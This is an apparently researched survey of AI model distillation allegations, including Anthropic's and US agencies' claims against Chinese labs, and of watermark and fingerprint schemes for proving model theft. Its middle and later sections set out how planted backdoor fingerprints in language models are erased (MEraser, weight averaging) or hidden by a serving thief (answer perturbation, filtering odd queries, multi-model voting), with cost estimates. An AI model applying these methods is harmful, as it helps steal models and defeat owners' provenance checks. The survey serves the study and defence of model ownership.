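|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
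| MiniMax | Over 13 million | None | None |

Anthropic reports that Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 accounts. It also links 5,380 accounts to Moonshot, 273 to Zhipu and more than 1,500 to Xiaomi. SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

In an earlier letter to two US senators, Anthropic gave a much lower count for Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between April and June (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*). The two periods overlap only partly, and the later count may include accounts that Anthropic had not yet identified when it wrote the letter.

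The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made similar accusations against six developers in their joint advisory of 8 September. They named StepFun as well as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and Z.ai, and wrote that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy.

None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. The six accused in September did not answer requests for comment from the outlet behind The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

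China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a normal technical and commercial matter, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). A foreign ministry spokesperson credited China's progress to its own technological strength. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* points out that this reply did not address the allegations against each company.

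### What the allegations can tell us about cost

Anthropic writes that distillation lets competitors acquire abilities "at a fraction of the cost" of developing them independently, but doesn't say what fraction. The three agencies also claim that distillation reduces the cost of training a leading model, but they don't estimate the saving either. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI industry as a whole.

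The price of the queries is hard to estimate from the number of exchanges, because an answer can be a few words or many pages long. At $25 per million tokens, the answers in 151 million exchanges would cost about $3.8 million if they averaged 1,000 tokens, and $38 million if they averaged 10,000. The developers may have paid much less. The NSA, CISA and the FBI describe teams of developers who saved money by sharing premium subscriptions bought in bulk, and Anthropic says some of the accounts relied on stolen payment cards or login details.

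The counts also don't measure how much of the material went into training. Moonshot allegedly passed its customers' requests on to Claude and returned the answers as if they came from its own model, but Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved at least some of them. Zhipu used many of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. On the other hand, the counts may leave out transcripts developers bought from resellers.

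The dispute over DeepSeek's costs has the same problem. The company became famous for a reported training cost of $5.6 million, but according to The Next Web, the agencies object that this figure leaves out data acquired through distillation. At $25 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens of answers would add only $250,000. The larger omission would be what DeepSeek would have spent to produce equally good data itself, which can't be estimated from the allegations.

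To measure the saving, someone would have to train the same base model twice, once with the teacher's answers and once without, until both versions were equally good. They would also have to include the cost of salaries and failed experiments for each version.

Defences can make copying more expensive. Anthropic now gives users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, and can require suspicious customers to verify their identity. According to Anthropic, its safeguards on cybersecurity questions led Zhipu to give up on its Fable model and turn to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model instead. A copier with several models to choose from can pick the one with the weakest defences.

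### Marks that pass into the student

Extraction removes a backdoor because ordinary answers don't show it, but a text watermark is present in those answers. If the teacher slightly favours green words, the student trains on millions of examples of that preference and may learn it along with the teacher's knowledge. Researchers call a watermark radioactive if it leaves a detectable preference in models trained on marked text.

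*TextSeal* (2026) tested three text watermarks in this way. The researchers trained students on a teacher's worked solutions to problems that the students could not already solve, then checked whether the students' predictions were biased towards the green tokens. They scored each stretch of context only once per solution, because a student might repeat a green token from earlier in the passage.

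All three watermarks passed into the students, with scores far above the threshold. The students improved by 10 to 15 per cent on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and those trained on marked solutions did about as well as those trained on unmarked ones. The watermarks therefore didn't make the answers less useful to a copier, who could not have noticed them from the students' results.

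Someone who steals the teacher's weights can usually avoid such marks by training a student on unmarked text. The watermark in *WoE Wrote It?* deals with this by putting the preference for green tokens into the weights. It works in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many parts, called experts. The model favours green tokens when certain experts are active.

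The student, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, has no experts, but it still learned the preference. The owner's test flagged 79.2 per cent of the student's texts when one watermarked model was the teacher and 81.1 per cent when another was. When the teachers were the unwatermarked versions, the test flagged 1.4 and 1.3 per cent.

With those rates, an owner could test ten texts and require at least five to be flagged. If the results for different texts are independent, a student of the marked model would reach that threshold about 99 per cent of the time, and an unrelated model about once in 8 million attempts.

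A student model can pick up a watermark even if the teacher only grades its answers. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Zhipu and Xiaomi all used Claude to judge answers. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), the student receives only numerical scores from the teacher, which the teacher's owner has adjusted to favour certain forms of answer and ways of solving a problem. The student learned these habits, and they remained detectable after further training, although deliberate attempts to remove them weakened them more.

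Counting green words does not work for marks based on habits, so these need a different measure. *Asking Back* (2026) studies marks in how a model interacts with its users. It tests the student and the teacher on questions that were not in the training data, then divides the student's rate of showing the habit by the teacher's to get the relative transfer rate. If the teacher shows a habit in 80 per cent of its answers and the student in 60 per cent, the relative transfer rate is 75 per cent. An owner would also need to know how often unrelated models show the same habit, since a common habit is weak evidence of copying.

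How an owner can test for a mark depends on their access to the suspect model. *TextSeal* examines the student's predictions for each token, which many commercial services don't reveal. *Watermark Basins* (2026) instead uses black-box access to look for distilled models. It contrasts this task, where the owner never trained the suspect model, with classical watermarking, where the owner marked it directly.

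A backdoor watermark found in a model shows that the model probably derives from the owner's weights, whereas a radioactive watermark shows that the student's training data contained text or scores from the teacher. The student's developer may have bought that text from a reseller or collected it from public websites without knowing its source, so the owner would still need other evidence, such as records of the accounts that sent the queries, to prove that the developer ran a distillation campaign.

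## Erasing or hiding fingerprints in language models

Owners of language models plant backdoor watermarks too, though researchers usually call them fingerprints. The trigger set consists of secret questions and their expected answers. A language model answers in sentences instead of choosing from a list of classes, which gives the owner more ways to hide a mark and a thief more ways to disguise it.

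### Secret questions and answers

*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente et al., 2025) describes several of these schemes. In one, Instructional Fingerprinting, the secret question asks the model to decrypt a message, and the expected reply starts with "Based on my fingerprint". The owner fine-tunes the model on a few such pairs. The training data also include near-copies of the question with random text in place of the secret message, which teach the model to reply that the message is random. Without these examples, anyone who asked a similar question might get the secret answer.

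Another scheme, Chain & Hash, uses uncommon but readable questions and picks the answers with a cryptographic calculation, which makes false claims of ownership harder. *The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a version with ten questions and 256 possible answers, in which the owner needs at least two matches. An unrelated model picking at random from the 256 answers would get at least one right about 4 per cent of the time, but two or more only about once in 1,500 tests.

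Planting a fingerprint takes little computing. Owners often train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts the model's output, and leave the original weights unchanged. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network that takes a description of the secret question and answer and produces a suitable adapter in one step. A developer could use it to give each licensee a copy with its own fingerprint to identify whose copy leaked.

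In tests on 15 models, 96 to 100 per cent of 300 new fingerprints worked. Chen and colleagues counted a fingerprint as working if it moved the model's replies towards the expected text by a margin that chance would produce less than 5 per cent of the time. An owner who used that threshold to check one suspect model for 300 licensees' fingerprints could expect about 15 false matches, so tracing a leak would need a stricter one.

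### What survives ordinary use

Most people who fine-tune or compress a model do so for reasons unrelated to its fingerprint. Compression often means quantisation, which rounds the model's weights to fewer digits to save memory. After the weights were rounded to 8 bits, 94 to 100 per cent of the fingerprints from *Prompt2Fingerprint* still worked. Most also survived fine-tuning on general instructions and on medical conversations.

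*R-CoT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the mark in the model's reasoning. A secret word in the question makes the model add unnecessary checks before it answers. After fine-tuning on a separate collection of mathematics problems, the secret word still triggered these checks at least 95.7 per cent of the time. The heaviest fine-tuning cut one model's accuracy on questions with the secret word from 84 to 64 per cent without removing the mark.

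The R-CoT paper reports no false positives, but that result comes from testing the marked model on questions without the secret word. An owner would also need to know how often unrelated models add similar checks, especially because the ownership test gives the suspect model special standing instructions.

Sun and colleagues compared six schemes under the same conditions. In their own, PROSE, the owner teaches the model to end its answers on one subject, such as school mathematics, with particular sentence constructions. To test a suspect model, the owner asks 100 ordinary questions on that subject, rather than secret ones, and counts how many answers end with one of those constructions. The table shows which marks the owner could still verify in Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba.

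| Scheme | What the owner looks for | Rounding to 4 bits | Deleting half the weights | Fine-tuning on four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | One match in 8 questions | Failed | Failed | Survived 3 |
| Chain & Hash | Two matches in 10 questions | Survived | Survived | Survived 2 |
| Scalable Fingerprinting | Enough matches in 1,024 questions | Failed | Failed | Survived none |
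| CTCC | Secret links between turns of a conversation | Survived | Failed | Survived 4 |
| Semantically conditioned watermark | Too many "green" words in mathematics answers | Survived | Survived | Survived 1 |
| PROSE | Sentence structures in 100 mathematics answers | Survived | Survived | Survived 4 |

All six survived rounding to 8 bits. PROSE passed in all 57 combinations of model and condition in the main comparison. It also carried over to a student model, which showed the mark on 57 of 100 test questions when 5 per cent of its 1,000 training answers were about mathematics.

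Other studies disagree about how well the older schemes withstand fine-tuning. Fu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, found that ordinary fine-tuning removed none of the three fingerprints they tested, including Chain & Hash and Instructional Fingerprinting. This may be because they planted the fingerprints by training all of the model's weights, while Sun and colleagues trained only adapters. This is a guess, since the models and training data also differed, but if it is right, an owner could make a fingerprint last longer by spending more on planting it.

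### Targeted erasure

*MEraser* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a two-stage method that removes fingerprints much better than ordinary fine-tuning does and does not require the secret question.

The first stage is to fine-tune the model on 300 questions paired with wrong answers. A planted fingerprint depends on a strong, memorised link between a question and an answer, and this training disrupts such links in general. It also makes the model worse at ordinary conversation. The second stage is to fine-tune the model on 600 questions with proper answers, which restores most of its ordinary ability but not the fingerprint's answers.

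Zhang and colleagues tested MEraser on three kinds of fingerprint in three models with about 7 billion parameters each. All nine marked models gave every secret answer before erasure and none afterwards. For Instructional Fingerprinting, the kind that was hardest to erase, 100 mismatched examples left about 40 per cent of the secret answers in place and 200 left about 14 per cent.

The effect on quality depended on the fingerprint. The table gives the perplexity of Llama-2-7B, where lower is better.

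| Fingerprint | With the fingerprint | After erasure | After recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 4.80 | 17.33 | 7.31 |
| UTF, which uses rare tokens | 9.31 | 5.35 | 4.48 |
| Chain & Hash | 6.71 | 5.53 | 4.65 |

In the last two rows, planting the fingerprint seems to have damaged the model, and the eraser's training repaired it. In the first row, perplexity ended about 52 per cent higher than it began. Zhang and colleagues describe the recovered models as close to the originals, which is generous for the first row. But another table in their paper gives 4.62 before and 4.72 after for what appears to be the same test, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

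Mistral-7B with the UTF fingerprint also lost between 1.7 and 7.8 percentage points on five further benchmarks. Recovery on 1,000 examples instead of 600 slightly improved most of the scores that the team measured again.

Methods that need less computation worked on some fingerprints. Averaging the marked model's weights with those of a related model, which takes no training, removed Instructional Fingerprinting and UTF but left more than half of the Chain & Hash answers. Zhang and colleagues also trained a reusable eraser, an adapter made once from the unmarked base model and then added to marked copies. It removed most fingerprints completely but left 37.5 per cent of the UTF answers in one case. The eraser needs the unmarked base model, which is easy to get if the owner built on an open model but impossible for most outsiders to get otherwise.

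### The computing needed for erasure

The gap between erasing a fingerprint and training a model is very large, because fine-tuning uses so little text. As an illustration, suppose that an attacker fine-tunes a model with 7 billion parameters on 10 million tokens. If the original pretraining used 2 trillion tokens and each token costs the same in both cases, the ratio is:

**10 million ÷ 2 trillion = 5 millionths**

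Pretraining such a model takes about 59,000 H100-hours, so the erasure would take about 0.3 H100-hours, or about 60 cents at $2 an hour.

The figures for MEraser allow a better estimate. The first stage took between 5 and 50 passes through its 300 examples, and the second took between 5 and 10 passes through its 600. Counting repeats, the model processed between 4,500 and 21,000 examples. Zhang and colleagues used four RTX 4090 graphics cards but don't give the running time or the length of the examples. Assuming 500 tokens per example, the total is between 2.3 and 10.5 million tokens.

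One of their models, Llama-2-7B, matches the illustration in size and amount of pretraining text, so erasure would cost an estimated 13 to 62 cents. The true figure may be lower because training an adapter skips part of the usual calculation, or higher because short runs on a few graphics cards use the hardware less efficiently than a large training run does.

These corrections hardly change the comparison. If the erasure ran ten times less efficiently and the attacker repeated it a hundred times to find good settings, it would take about 300 H100-hours and cost about $600, or 0.5 per cent of the $118,000 for pretraining. Zhang and colleagues limited themselves to 10 per cent of the original training cost, which would have allowed about 5,900 H100-hours.

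Erasure would still be far cheaper than training a new model even if it lowered the model's quality. If the damaged model were only as good as one that cost a tenth as much to train as the original, a 62-cent erasure would still cost less than 0.01 per cent of training that weaker model. The attacker's larger expenses are the time of someone who can run the method and judge the result, and the value of any ability the model loses.

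### Later tests of MEraser

Fu and colleagues found that MEraser removed between 90 and 100 per cent of the secret answers for all three of their fingerprints, but that it needed different settings for each one. An attacker who doesn't know which fingerprint a model carries can't tell which settings are right. The safe choice is to use the settings for the fingerprint that is hardest to remove, but those settings also damage the model most.

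*SAME* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mark that makes this problem worse for the attacker. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. SAME gives every token a second, secret embedding and trains the model to handle text in either form. Only the owner knows the secret embeddings, so only the owner can use them to query the model.

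SAME tested MEraser on its own mark, using 500 mismatched examples and 1,000 normal ones. The more the erasure weakened the model's response to the secret embeddings, the worse its ordinary answers became. The normal examples restored the ordinary answers, but they also restored the response to the secret embeddings. The mark depends on the model's general understanding of language, so the attacker couldn't remove it without making the model less useful.

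This is encouraging for owners, but MEraser was designed for memorised question-and-answer pairs, and an attack designed for SAME might do better. Adding the protection also takes more work. Song and colleagues trained the model for ten passes through about 51,500 examples, roughly 25 times as many as in the longest MEraser run.

The more serious limit is that the owner has to feed embeddings directly into the suspect model. A public chat service accepts only text, so SAME is of little use against a thief who sells answers from a private server.

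### Hiding the fingerprint

A thief who runs the model as a service can also leave the fingerprint in the weights and control the service's answers. *iSeal* (2025) presents a fingerprint meant to resist this. It points out that a test requiring an exact match is likely to fail because the thief controls both the weights and the process that produces answers.

Nasery and colleagues studied this kind of evasion in detail. Their attacker has the marked weights and runs the model as a public service, while the owner can only send questions and read replies. The attacker knows how the fingerprinting method works but not the secret questions and answers. The researchers assume that the attacker has no other model of equal quality, since an attacker with one would have little reason to use a stolen copy.

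They identify four weaknesses in the ten schemes they examined:

- **Exact answers.** Many owners look for a particular memorised word or phrase, so a small change to the reply can be enough to spoil the test. Seven of the ten schemes share this weakness.
- **Excessive confidence.** A model is often far more certain of a memorised secret answer than of an ordinary one. A service can notice this and interfere only with suspicious replies, which keeps the rest useful.
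- **Strange questions.** Some secret questions are strings of unrelated characters that no customer would type. A small language model can recognise them, and the service can refuse to answer.
- **Shared patterns.** Some marks put the same statistical pattern into many answers. If the pattern leaks into ordinary replies, the attacker can learn part of it and suppress it.

Nasery and colleagues report that their attacks made between 65 and 100 per cent of each scheme's secret questions fail, and 100 per cent for eight of the ten schemes. Some of those figures apply to an owner who checks answers strictly. The next table gives results against more lenient checks where the researchers tested them. Usefulness is the attacked model's average score on four benchmarks, relative to its score without the attack.

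| Fingerprint | Secret questions that failed | Usefulness lost |
|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 100% | Under 5% |
| Perinucleus | 100% | Under 5% |
| Implicit Fingerprints | 100% | About 5% to 10% |
| Chain & Hash | 95% | Under 6% |
| FPEdit | About 90% | About 10% |
| EditMF | About 95% on a Qwen model, 70% on a Llama model | Almost none |
| ProFLingo, RoFL and MergePrint | 100% | Almost none |
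| Domain-specific watermark | 65% | 8% |

The attack's 65 per cent success rate against the domain-specific watermark is far from enough to hide it, because that rate applies to single questions and an owner can ask many. The other 35 per cent of questions still gave a result that an unmarked model would produce less than 1 per cent of the time. Suppose the owner asks 20 such questions and requires three positive results. If the results are independent, the owner would detect a stolen copy about 99 per cent of the time and wrongly flag an unmarked model about once in 1,000 tests.

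The same reasoning applies to Chain & Hash, where Nasery and colleagues planted 128 secret answers. If 95 per cent of them fail, about six still work, while an unrelated model with a one-in-256 chance of giving each answer would match 0.5 on average. An attacker therefore has to suppress nearly all of the answers to avoid detection by an owner who has many questions to test.

### One payment or one per question

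Some forms of evasion add almost nothing to the cost of running a service. Changing how the software picks its words takes hardly any computing, though it reduces the model's usefulness by the few per cent shown in the table. Screening for strange questions requires a second model to process everything that customers send, but Nasery and colleagues used models with about a billion parameters or fewer. If the main model has 7 billion parameters, this screening adds at most about a seventh to the computing needed to process each question, and nothing to the computing needed to write the answer.

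Fu and colleagues studied a more expensive approach, in which three models answer every question together. Only the model that memorised a secret answer gives it a high probability, so the other two can outvote that model. Combining the models' choices word by word suppressed every secret answer, while comparing their complete replies suppressed between 78 and 100 per cent on average, depending on the fingerprint. Together, the three models were usually at least as accurate as the best of them alone.

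Three models of similar size need about three times as much computing as one, for every customer and for as long as the service runs. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, compared with about six in training. For extra models of the same size as the stolen one, the comparison with pretraining is:

**Extra running cost ÷ pretraining cost = (2 × extra models × tokens served) ÷ (6 × pretraining tokens)**

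Running two extra models uses as much additional computing as a 10-million-token erasure once the service has processed 15 million tokens, or 30,000 answers of 500 tokens each. A busy service could reach that in a day, and after that erasure takes less computing overall.

The cost of running the two extra models takes much longer to match the cost of pretraining. For a model trained on 2 trillion tokens, they would have to process 3 trillion tokens, or about 6 billion answers. For a service that generates a million answers a month, they would add about 10 H100-hours, or $20, to the monthly bill. Chips usually work less efficiently when generating text than when training, so the real cost could be several times higher, but it would still be small compared with $118,000.

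The difference between the two costs matters most for popular services and large models. Evasion protects only the service that performs it, so the fingerprint works again if someone gets the weights and runs them with ordinary software.

The two helpers in the main voting experiments were recent open models from Meta and Alibaba, about as large as the stolen model and in some cases newer. A thief who can run those for free may not need the stolen one. If the stolen model is much better than any free one, voting with the helpers may make its answers worse, but Fu and colleagues did not test that case.

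### What owners can do

The simplest defence is to match answers less strictly. An owner can require the secret answer at the start of the model's reply, accept it anywhere in the reply, or look only for a keyword. In one test of Instructional Fingerprinting, the simplest attack made 80 per cent of the answers fail under the strict rule but only 38 per cent under the keyword rule. Stronger attacks raised the failure rate under the keyword rule to 87.5 per cent, so looser matching made evasion harder but did not prevent it.

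Accepting a fingerprint's answer anywhere in the reply, instead of only at the start, also makes false matches more likely. One FPEdit fingerprint pairs the phrase "ML CONFERENCE" with the answer "NeurIPS", a leading machine learning conference. Under the strict rule, an unrelated model would have to begin its reply with "NeurIPS" to pass. Under the looser rule, many unrelated models would pass by listing well-known conferences.

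Owners could try to remove the telltale confidence by training the model less strongly to give the fingerprint answer. But Nasery and colleagues warn that ordinary fine-tuning erases weakly trained answers more easily, so owners would still risk losing the mark.

Natural questions are harder for a thief to filter out, because blocking them would mean blocking customers. PROSE takes this furthest, since its test questions are ordinary mathematics problems. The difficulty is that unrelated models answer ordinary questions sensibly, and some of their answers will contain the owner's chosen structures by chance. Sun and colleagues estimated from unmarked models that this happens in at most 2.95 per cent of answers. They then set the threshold for 100 questions so that the chance of a false match is at most 1 in 1,000:

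**100 × 0.0295 + √(100 ÷ 2 × ln 1,000) ≈ 21.5, rounded up to 22**

The formula sets a cautious threshold of 22 matches. If the answers are independent, an unmarked model would reach 10 matches only about once in 1,000 tests. The marked Qwen2.5-3B gave 98 matches, so an attacker would have to spoil more than three quarters of the answers to get under the threshold.

The estimate of 2.95 per cent is the weak point because it comes from only a few unmarked models. A model that another developer independently trained to end its mathematics answers in a similar way could exceed it many times over. The owner would need to test a wide range of unrelated models before accusing anyone. Wu and colleagues use multiple-choice questions, which avoid arguments about whether two sentences match, but a model that guesses among four options will be right about a quarter of the time, so the owner needs more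 questions.

A statistical test can also work without a planted answer. In *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) collect a suspect model's replies and calculate how probable each word is according to the owner's model and several unrelated open models. If the replies fit the owner's model unusually well, the suspect probably derives from it. The method needs only the text of the suspect's replies, and it works even though a model's answers to the same question vary randomly.

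Yang and colleagues fixed the rate of false matches at 3 per cent and measured the share of derived models each method detected. Their method detected between 54 and 100 per cent, depending on the original model, while methods that compare the wording of replies detected between 33 and 76 per cent. A 3 per cent rate of false matches may be acceptable when an owner is deciding which services to investigate, but it is thirty times the rate that Sun and colleagues allowed. The test covered derived models that had been fine-tuned, merged, compressed or given new instructions, but not models whose replies a thief was deliberately altering to avoid detection.

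Sun and colleagues leave a similar question open for PROSE. A thief who watched enough of the owner's tests, or worked out some of the secret sentence structures, could rewrite those sentences or train the model to avoid them.

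## Watermarks designed to make removal expensive

Most of the watermarks described so far are easy to remove because the model's ordinary task doesn't depend on them. Several teams have tried to make the task depend on the watermark, or to train the model so that the watermark survives changes to its weights. Others have tried to prove that removing a watermark must damage the model.

### Entangled watermarks

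Each layer of a network turns a picture into a list of numbers called a representation. With a standard backdoor watermark, trigger pictures and ordinary photographs can have very different representations, so an attacker can change how the model handles the triggers without much effect on the photographs. In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed entangled watermarks, a method that trains the model to give both kinds of picture similar representations. Erasing the watermark should then also make the model worse at its ordinary task. A student model trained on the original model's answers to ordinary photographs should also pick up the watermark, because the answers and the watermark depend on the same parts of the network.

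Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this on CIFAR-10 in *Class-feature Watermark*. The marked model gave 99.9 per cent of the secret answers, and two student models trained with 25,000 queries to it gave more than 99 per cent. The watermark lowered the marked model's accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points.

Xiao and colleagues write that eight earlier removal methods fail against entangled watermarks, but their results are more mixed. Four of the methods left more than 95 per cent of the secret answers in place. Three others left between 13 and 23.6 per cent, compared with 17.5 per cent for unmarked models on the same test.

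They then designed a stronger attack. The attacker alters some ordinary photographs in the direction that most misleads the model, gives them random labels, and fine-tunes the model on them together with unaltered photographs. This scrambles the model's answers to pictures that differ somewhat from ordinary photographs, as triggers made by adding a pattern to a photograph are likely to do. The attacker also pushes the weights of the last layer away from their old values. The attack cut the rate of secret answers by 91.25 percentage points, to about 9 per cent, and lowered accuracy by only 0.54 points.

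The attacker needs the weights and 5 per cent of the training data, or 2,500 pictures. The paper gives no running time. As a rough limit, 100 passes over those pictures and an equal number of altered ones would process as many pictures as ten passes over the full training set, while training such a classifier usually takes dozens of passes. Entanglement made several older attacks fail, but it offered little protection against an attack designed to defeat it.

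### The class-feature watermark

Xiao and colleagues also propose a mark that avoids this weakness. The owner collects pictures of many different things outside the model's task and trains the model to put them all in one invented class. Because these pictures are not altered copies of ordinary photographs, scrambling the model's answers around those photographs harms the mark less.

The training also aims to make the average representation of the watermark pictures similar to that of ordinary pictures, as in an entangled watermark. It further aims to keep the watermark pictures' representations close together, even after the kind of change that extraction causes. An extracted CIFAR-10 model scored 94 per cent on the owner's test with both additions and 70 per cent with neither.

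The owner's test is more lenient than usual. After a removal attack, many of the watermark pictures move together from the invented class into a second class, which Xiao and colleagues say the owner can predict. The owner therefore adds the shares of pictures in the two classes. In one experiment, the share in the invented class alone fell from 100 to 19.6 per cent, although the representations still formed a clear cluster.

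The table gives scores on the lenient test. The last column has two figures because the team used two extraction methods.

| Task | Unmarked model | Marked model after the removal attack | Extracted copies after the removal attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 12.0% | 96.7% | 74.7% and 79.3% |
| CIFAR-20 (photographs) | 6.7% | 96.7% | 64.7% and 70.7% |
| ImageNette (photographs) | 11.4% | 95.3% | 73.3% and 76.7% |
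| DBPedia (text) | 15.4% | 94.9% | 80.6% and 88.7% |
| Speech Commands (audio) | 8.7% | 95.3% | 79.4% and 82.1% |

According to the paper's abstract, at least 70.15 per cent of the mark remains after extraction and removal, but the lowest figure in the paper's results is 64.7 per cent. That is still far above an unmarked model's score.

These are good results against an attacker who first extracts a model and then tries to remove its watermark. But Xiao and colleagues designed the removal attack for marks made from altered photographs. An attacker who knew about the invented class might instead collect unrelated pictures and train the model to assign them to many different classes. That would take no more computing than other fine-tuning, and the pictures would need no human labels.

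### Null embedding and rival marks

A thief can also add a second watermark to a stolen model and claim to own it. Li and colleagues found this easy with existing watermarks. Using 5,000 of the original training pictures and at most ten passes through the data, they added a rival watermark to models that already carried one designed by Adi and colleagues. The models then gave 93 to 98 per cent of the rival watermark's secret answers.

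Their alternative, null embedding, has to be part of the training from the start. The owner derives a secret pattern of black and white pixels, usually six by six, from a digital signature. To apply the pattern to a picture, the owner sets the white pixels to 2,000 and the black ones to −2,000, although ordinary pixel values run from 0 to 1. The model then learns two rules:

- When a picture contains the pattern, the model still gives the correct answer.
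- When a picture contains the pattern with black and white swapped, the model always gives one chosen answer.

The first rule is the null embedding. Li and colleagues think it confines training to solutions that suit this pattern. To apply the same rule to a different pattern, a thief would have to undo much of what the model has learned and retrain it.

Experiments on MNIST support the claim that planting a rival mark is no better than training from scratch. Training a new model with the rival mark took about 100,000 batches of pictures. Adding the rival mark to a model that already had a watermark took about ten times as many, even with all the training data. With 1 per cent of the data, a million batches recovered only about half of the accuracy.

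The claim doesn't extend to removing the first mark. A thief who only wants to hide the theft doesn't need a rival mark. In tests on six tasks, ten passes of training towards a rival mark (or one pass for the largest dataset) reduced the owner's mark to between 2 and 12 per cent. Ordinary accuracy also fell to between 11 and 36 per cent. The owner's mark was therefore easy to destroy, but it was expensive to make the model useful again while training it to follow the new pattern.

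In separate removal tests by Li and colleagues, fifty passes of fine-tuning left both the watermark and the accuracy unchanged, and pruning hurt performance on the ordinary task before it disrupted the watermark. Many backdoor watermarks are less resistant. But Chen and colleagues showed with REFIT that fine-tuning can fail to remove a watermark at one learning rate and succeed at a higher one, so these tests don't rule out an attack that takes little compute.

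As with a trigger set, the pattern has to stay secret, because anyone who learns it can corrupt the mark with a little training. Verification requires the model to follow both rules at least 80 per cent of the time, so an attacker only needs to push one of them below that rate.

Evasion may be even easier. A service that limits every pixel to the normal range would change the values of 2,000 and −2,000 before the picture reached the model. This takes almost no computation and has no effect on ordinary customers.

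Null embedding has relatively little effect on training time or accuracy. Marked models reached at least 95 per cent of the accuracy of unmarked ones within 115 per cent of the training time.

### Training against nearby unmarked models

Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability*, looked at why small changes to the weights so often remove a backdoor. They found many accurate models without the mark whose weights differed only slightly from the marked model's. An attacker who fine-tunes the marked model can easily end up with one of them.

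Their remedy is to simulate this danger during training. Each round searches for a small change to the weights that most damages the mark, then adjusts the model so that it would still give the secret answers after that change. This pushes the nearest unmarked models further away. It improved resistance to many removal attacks, but it protects only the region that the search covers, which a longer or differently directed attack can leave.

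*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to language models. Its watermark identifies text the model generated rather than who owns the model, but it is stored in the weights, so removing it means changing them. One way to do that is merging, which averages the weights of related models.

During training, the software temporarily averages the marked model with its unmarked original, in varying proportions, and adjusts the marked model so that the averaged model also produces marked text. With one common merging method, the share of marked texts that the owner could detect was 25 percentage points higher on average, and up to 51 points higher, than with the usual way of training the mark.

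The benefit is mostly limited to merging. Fine-tuning on a particular subject, such as German or mathematics, still reduced detection on that subject from about 98 per cent to between 15 and 25 per cent. Detection on other subjects fell to between 28 and 40 per cent.

An owner can also use more data to train the mark into the model. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) trained a text mark into a small GPT-2 model, using 40 million tokens for one version and 9 billion for another. They then fine-tuned both versions for 2,500 steps on general web text. The owner could still detect the mark in 73 per cent of texts from the 40-million-token version and 84 per cent of texts from the 9-billion-token version. When the fine-tuning data was about mathematics, the figures were 66 and 91 per cent.

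The owner thus used 225 times as much text for a modest gain against one kind of fine-tuning and a larger gain against another. For the earlier example of a 7-billion-parameter model, training on 9 billion tokens would cost roughly $700, including running the model that supplies the marked predictions. That is less than 1 per cent of the $118,000 pretraining cost, though a larger model may need more than 9 billion tokens for the same benefit.

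### A proof that removal costs quality

In *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024) try to prove that an attacker can't remove a watermark without making the model worse. Like Scharff and colleagues, they aim to mark text rather than prove who owns the model.

Before a language model picks the next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Its last layer can add a fixed number, called a bias, to each token's score. To watermark the model, the owner draws a secret random number for each token from a bell curve with standard deviation ε and adds it to the token's bias. Tokens with a positive secret number then appear slightly more often. To test a passage, the owner adds up the secret numbers of the different tokens in it and checks whether the total is unusually high.

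The proof uses a removal game like the one Adi and colleagues defined, but the attacker receives only the marked model and can't ask for correct labels. The attacker wins by returning an unmarked version that loses less than a set amount of quality.

Christ and colleagues measure the loss of quality as the straight-line distance between the attacker's biases and the original, unmarked ones. For a vocabulary of *n* tokens, planting the mark moves the biases by a distance of about ε√n. The theorem says that an attacker who removes the mark will almost certainly end up at a distance of more than:

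**εn ÷ √(log n)**

For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this is about 57 times as far as the owner moved the biases, if we ignore constant factors.

Removing the watermark ruins the model because the attacker doesn't know which direction to move the biases. A step straight back towards the original biases would remove the mark and improve the model. But there are 50,000 dimensions, so a random step is almost perpendicular to that direction. To move far enough back by chance, the attacker has to take a step so large that it ruins the model.

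The argument assumes that, after seeing the marked model, the attacker's estimate of the original biases is centred on the marked ones, with the same uncertainty ε in every direction. Christ and colleagues explain that some assumption like this is needed to rule out attackers who could train their own model. The proof for detecting the mark in text also assumes that the attacker changes only the biases in the last layer.

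The mark was tested by adding more random noise to the biases of OPT-6.7B, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters. With the strongest version of the mark, noise twice as large as the mark reduced the quality score to zero out of 100, while the owner could still detect the mark in at least half of the texts. This fits the theorem, but adding random noise is a weak attack because the attacker doesn't try to learn the original biases.

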